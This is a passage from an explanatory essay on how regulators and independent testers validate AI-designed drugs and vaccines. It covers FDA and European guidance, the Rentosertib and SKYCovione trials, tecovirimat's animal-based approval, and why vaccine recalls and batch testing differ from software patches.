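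Regulators have set separate expectations for AI used to produce evidence about medicines. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 describes seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough to support a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Developers first state the question the model will help answer and how much depends on the answer. Models with riskier uses should be tested more rigorously. The guidance does not cover models used only for drug discovery. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart published ten shared, non-binding principles for using AI in drug development.

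In July 2025, European regulators proposed stricter manufacturing rules that would keep generative AI, including language models, out of decisions that directly affect patient safety or product quality. Manufacturers could use simpler models that always give the same output for the same input, but would have to test them on data separate from the training data.

The US government's conditions for research funding focus on whether the research itself is dangerous. A May 2025 executive order restricted funding for experiments that could make pathogens more harmful, and required officials to revise the rules on buying DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Neither condition requires independent testing of vaccines or drugs that come out of the research.

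In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing of antibodies and accept other evidence, including AI predictions of toxicity. Good predictions could be an improvement, because animals are often poor stand-ins for people. But validation would be less independent if the model that predicts toxicity was trained on the same data as the model that designed the antibody, because both may miss the same danger (a common-cause failure). A laboratory test on human cells would then be a better second check than another prediction.

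For most AI-designed products, the only published tests come from the developers and their partners. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is further along in testing than most. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. In June 2025, it reported a 12-week trial of 71 patients at hospitals in China. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo.

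Doctors outside Insilico treated the patients, and neither they nor the patients knew who was getting the drug. This protects the result from much of the developer's bias. But Insilico paid for the trial, and its employees helped write the report. The groups were also too small to settle whether the drug works.

The closest thing to an approved AI-designed vaccine is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers at the University of Washington designed its protein particle using computational methods older than today's generative models. SK bioscience, a South Korean company, still had to test the vaccine in a trial with 4,037 adults before South Korea's regulator approved it in June 2022.

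Countermeasures against biological attack are harder to test, because nobody can ethically expose people to anthrax or smallpox to see whether a drug works. The FDA can approve such drugs based on animal studies and safety tests in human volunteers, if there is good reason to expect the same effect in people. It approved tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018. A later trial, run by the US National Institutes of Health and Congolese researchers, tested the drug in patients with mpox, a related disease. Their sores healed no faster with the drug than with a placebo. The drug may still work against smallpox, but the result shows how uncertain it can be to predict a drug's effect in people from animal studies. The same uncertainty would apply to an AI-designed drug for smallpox, however well it had done in computer tests.

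### Where the comparison with software fails

An outsider can't rebuild a vaccine or an antibody exactly, the way software can be rebuilt from source code. A laboratory can check that an antibody matches its genetic sequence, but the product also depends on the living cells that make it, what those cells feed on and how the manufacturer purifies it. Two careful manufacturers working from the same sequence will get slightly different products. Regulators therefore can't require an exact match, so they set an acceptable range for each property, and someone has to decide how wide that range should be.

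The pig virus in Rotarix probably came from an ingredient, so it would not have appeared in any design file. A factory could also contaminate a vaccine that an AI had designed perfectly. Each batch therefore needs its own tests, even if the previous batch passed all of them.

A recall also helps much less with a vaccine than with a patch. A company can withdraw a bad patch and restore the previous version, although it can't recover data stolen in the meantime. Recalling Cutter's vaccine protected only the children who had not yet received it. The vaccination could not be reversed for the 401,000 who had, and some of them passed the virus on to people who had never had the vaccine. Vaccines therefore warrant much more testing before release than most software gets. A gradual rollout would also help less with a vaccine than it would have with CrowdStrike's rules, because polio takes days or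 weeks to develop.

Manufacturers of biological products can preserve some of the evidence by keeping samples of each batch and of the materials that went into it. Investigators can then apply tests that did not exist when the batch was made. When the CDC developed a better method, Dugway had only 33 of its 86 batches left in its stores to retest.
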